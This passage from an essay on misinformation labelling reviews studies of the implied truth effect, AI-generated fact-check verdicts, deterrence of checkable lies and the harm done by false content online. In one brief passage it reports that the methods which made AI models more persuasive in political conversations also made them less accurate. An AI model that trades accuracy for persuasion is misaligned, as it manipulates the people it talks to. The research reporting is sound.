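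Whether labels reduce the spread of falsehoods overall then depends on how many falsehoods get one. If W is the drop for a labelled falsehood and T is the rise for an unlabelled one, labels do more good than harm only when the share of falsehoods with a label is above

T / (W + T)

The sharing figures give a threshold of 6.4 / (13.7 + 6.4), or about 32%. The accuracy ratings from the first experiment give about 21%.

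A lookup that catches only crude falsehoods probably falls far below both thresholds. Suppose it flags 50 of 1,000 false posts and readers respond as they did in the second experiment. If one person sees each post, the flags prevent about 7 shares of the flagged posts and add about 61 shares of the other 950. The real increase should be much smaller, because the researchers had told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. People who expect a platform to check very little have less reason to trust an unflagged post.

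The unflagged falsehoods are also the hardest to recognise. A platform that flagged the invented licence number but not the cardiologist's post could make the cardiologist more convincing. Pennycook and colleagues raise this concern about partisan stories that present real events misleadingly and conspiracy theories built from a series of true events.

Automation reduces one part of the problem, the delay before a disputed article is labeled. An automated lookup takes seconds, whereas in 2017 Facebook needed more than three days to label an article after fact-checkers had disputed it, according to a leaked email. During those days, the article could seem more credible because other stories had labels and it did not.

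Other tests of the implied truth effect have had mixed results. The experiment that compared "Disputed" with "Rated false" found that these tags didn't change belief in unlabelled headlines. But *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labelling only some AI-generated images made people judge unlabelled content to be more authentic. The labels also made people less likely to believe true claims that appeared with an AI-generated image. The effect therefore seems real, but its size in the laboratory is a poor guide to its size on a platform.

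### Labelling what a check has confirmed

Pennycook and colleagues propose labelling confirmed claims as well, so that readers know nobody has checked the unlabelled ones. In their second experiment, 38.3% of participants who saw only "FALSE" labels thought fact-checkers had verified the unlabelled headlines, compared with 16.0% of those who saw both labels. Participants who saw both labels were also slightly less willing to share unlabelled false headlines than those who saw no labels.

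The remedy disadvantages honest authors whose work nobody has checked. Willingness to share unlabelled true headlines fell from 40.9% to 35.2%. On a large platform, most true posts would be unlabelled.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) suggests a similar remedy for images: labelling both AI-generated and human-made faces. Nobody has yet tested whether this would make people less confident about unlabelled faces. In the study, which included a laboratory experiment with 30 people, participants' responses followed an incorrect label more closely than the face's true origin. Participants had no reliable way to tell that the label was wrong.

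The word "true" needs more care in a lookup tool's labels than in those of a fact-checker who has read the whole story. The tool would confirm the cardiologist's licence and the eleven deaths, and a "TRUE" label would then help the post mislead people. A better label would name what the tool checked, for example "Licence confirmed on 3 December. This check did not cover the medical claims." None of these experiments tested whether readers would distinguish the confirmed licence from the unchecked medical claims.

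A platform can also ask people to think about accuracy without judging any post. Because no posts are flagged, people have no reason to treat unflagged ones as verified. Glauser describes a 2023 study by Hause Lin and colleagues that tested ads with this message. Among Facebook users who had shared misinformation before, the ads reduced further sharing by 2.6%, and on Twitter by up to 6.3%. The effect is small, but the Facebook test covered 33 million users and the ads needed no fact-checkers.

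### How readers respond to AI verdicts

In an early experiment, a language model's verdicts didn't help readers overall and sometimes misled them. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 political headlines, half true and half false, to 2,159 Americans. One group saw verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5, a second could choose to see them, a third saw human fact-checks and a fourth saw neither.

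ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, calling three true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13.

The researchers measured how well people could tell true headlines from false ones by subtracting the share of false headlines they believed from the share of true headlines they believed. This score was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who had to see ChatGPT's verdicts than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The harm was clearer for particular verdicts. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in false headlines with an unsure verdict rose by 9.12 points.

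Human fact-checks improved the score by about 18 points, almost entirely because people believed more of the true headlines. This is another sign that confirming true claims can help as much as flagging false ones.

The rise in belief after an "unsure" verdict suggests that "no record" could have a similar effect. Some participants may have taken the model's failure to refute a headline as partial support for it. The evidence is thin, since only two false headlines received the "unsure" verdict. A tool that reports "no record" should still explain that its search neither supports nor refutes the claim.

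People who chose to open ChatGPT's verdicts were much more likely to believe false headlines than people who didn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly labeled them false. But the verdicts may not have caused this difference, since people may have opened them mainly for headlines they already found plausible.

ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, and current models with web search would confirm many more true headlines. But they still make mistakes that could mislead a trusting reader. Glauser reports that in 2025 data from Renault, Mosleh and Rand, Grok and Perplexity rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had marked as misleading. Rating a misleading post as true is worse than leaving it unflagged, because it endorses the post.

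Newer studies suggest that readers accept warnings from AI about as readily as warnings from people. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) compared warnings attributed to AI, fact-checkers, other users and the platform. All four reduced trust in false posts. The AI warnings reduced it slightly more, but not consistently enough to show a real advantage.

Hegemann (*AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, 2025) recruited 1,450 US Republicans for a simulated social media feed. The posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Participants could react, repost or comment. The study randomly varied whether a post carried a fact-check and who had supposedly written the fact-check.

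Fact-checks reduced engagement with misleading posts from 57.5% to 55.7%. AI labels worked best, while labels from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased. In a 2020 experiment, however, AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information, so attitudes may have changed as people got used to chatbots.

The reduction in Hegemann's study is about 3% of the original engagement, far less than the nearly 25% drop in sharing that Martel and Rand found. The two aren't directly comparable, because Hegemann's measure of engagement included comments, which people also use to disagree with posts. Republicans may also be harder to persuade when the statement comes from their own party's leader.

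The form of the verdict also matters. *More Than Just Warnings* (Tang, Rohles and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain true-or-false verdict with one that gave the probability that a post was true, in an experiment with 537 people. The probabilities led to more nuanced opinions and made people more willing to use such a system. They suit an open-web check, where the evidence is often mixed, but would add little to a licence check unless the match was uncertain.

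### Giving up or switching to claims that pass

When claims are checked, some deceivers may give up because they lose more than they gain by lying, while others may switch to claims that pass the checks.

Suppose an invented licence number earns the man with the herbal drink $100 a day if nobody catches it, and being caught costs him $50. The phrase "years of clinical experience" earns $40 and carries no risk. If a program catches a share d of invented numbers, inventing one earns on average

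100 × (1 − d) − 50 × d = 100 − 150d

Once d passes 0.4, the seller earns more from the vague phrase than from an invented number, so he switches. At d = 0.8, inventing a number would lose him $20 a day, but he would stop selling only if the vague phrase earned less than the account costs to run. The check does help his customers, who now spend less on the drink.

The best evidence that the prospect of a check can deter people from making inaccurate claims comes from politicians. Before the 2012 election, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to randomly chosen state legislators in nine American states, warning that a bad fact-check could damage their reputations. These legislators were less likely than other legislators to receive a negative rating from PolitiFact or to have their accuracy publicly questioned. This happened to few legislators in either group, so the result rests on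 a small number of cases. The prospect of a check may also deter anonymous sellers less, because they have no election to lose.

*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that visible corrective notes on X make people more likely to delete or retract their misleading posts, and quicker to do so. But a note can also draw attention to the post and bring its author more likes and followers.

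Authors who withdraw a post may not change their habits. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) gives its main finding in its title. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025), which covers 3,516 posts from 2024 by 2,142 accounts, found that notes don't drive followers away, so authors may also have little to fear from their audience.

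Publicly correcting people can worsen what they share afterward. In a Twitter field experiment published in 2021, Mosleh, Martel, Eckles and Rand had accounts publicly correct users who had posted false political news. The content those users then shared was more partisan, more toxic and from lower-quality sources.

Many of the corrected users probably believed what they had posted, and a penalty for lying can't deter someone who doesn't think they are lying. These results are therefore less discouraging about deterring deception than they seem. Studies of corrected users also can't measure whether other people post fewer falsehoods because they might get a note.

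Some people have adapted to automated moderation. In 2021 NBC News found anti-vaccine groups on Facebook that had taken names such as "Dance Party" to avoid detection, and in 2022 the BBC reported that some groups used a carrot emoji in place of the word "vaccine". These groups changed how they wrote their claims more than the claims themselves. They were evading software that searched for words, which is easier than getting a claim past software that checks it against a source.

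Evidence that people replace checkable lies with evasive ones comes mainly from laboratory experiments, in which players who faced a fine for lying pretended not to know instead. Nobody seems to have measured how many people switch outside the laboratory. Press Gazette's count of doubtful experts, for example, covers a single period, so it can't show whether publishers' checks on experts made PR companies more honest or only more careful.

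Measuring such a change would be difficult even with good data. Flags could become rarer because deceivers gave up, because they learned to pass the checks, or because AI models invent less, which is Charlotin's main explanation for the recent fall in court cases. To tell these explanations apart, a platform could introduce a licence check in randomly chosen regions first, then have people examine a sample of health posts from every region. If flagged licences became rarer but misleading posts didn't, deceivers would have switched to methods the check doesn't catch.

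### How much harm false content online does

These effects matter less if false content online does little harm. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan, Duncan Watts and two colleagues argued that public debate exaggerates the problem. They wrote that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that most of it is seen by a small group who already want it.

In a 2019 study of the 2016 US election, Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of the Twitter users they followed accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news sites. In 2023, Gregory Eady and colleagues examined the Russian influence campaign on Twitter during the same election. They found that 1% of users accounted for about 70% of the exposure to the campaign's posts, and that there was no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting.

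Sceptics add that persuasion is hard. People mostly choose sources they already agree with and dismiss claims that contradict their beliefs. Even when a false story convinces someone, the belief may fade when trusted news outlets don't confirm it. Most posts also get almost no attention. On this view, belief in conspiracy theories results more often from distrust in institutions than from what people read online.

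Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues argued the opposite in *Nature* the same year. One of their examples was the false claim that Joe Biden had stolen the 2020 election. Millions of Americans came to believe it, and it preceded the attack on the US Capitol. A sceptic can answer that this claim spread mainly through a president and the news media, so it shows the power of political leaders more than the power of social media posts.

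A small audience can still do serious damage, as the riot in Southport showed. This damage would not show up in population-wide averages, because a claim that leaves 99.9% of people unmoved may still bring a crowd to one street. It is hard to say how much of the riot was due to the false name, though, since some rioters may have been looking for a reason to riot.

The claim that persuasion is hard is also less certain now. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. The conversations shifted their opinions, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, so the experiments don't show that a propagandist could get people to listen.

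The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. Studies of exposure usually count links to sites known for false stories, which leaves out misleading stories from respectable newspapers. In the estimates for vaccine content on Facebook, unflagged links had a far larger effect than flagged ones. This fits the sceptics' view of outright falsehoods, but not their broader conclusion that misleading content does little harm. Watts worked on both the Facebook study and the sceptical article, and the two are compatible. If both are right, the falsehoods a lookup can catch are only a small part of what misleads the public about vaccines.

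Most of the sceptics' evidence concerns politics, so it is of little use in judging the man with the herbal drink. He can do harm without changing an election or reaching many people. A person with type 1 diabetes who stops taking insulin because a supposed doctor recommended the drink can die within days.
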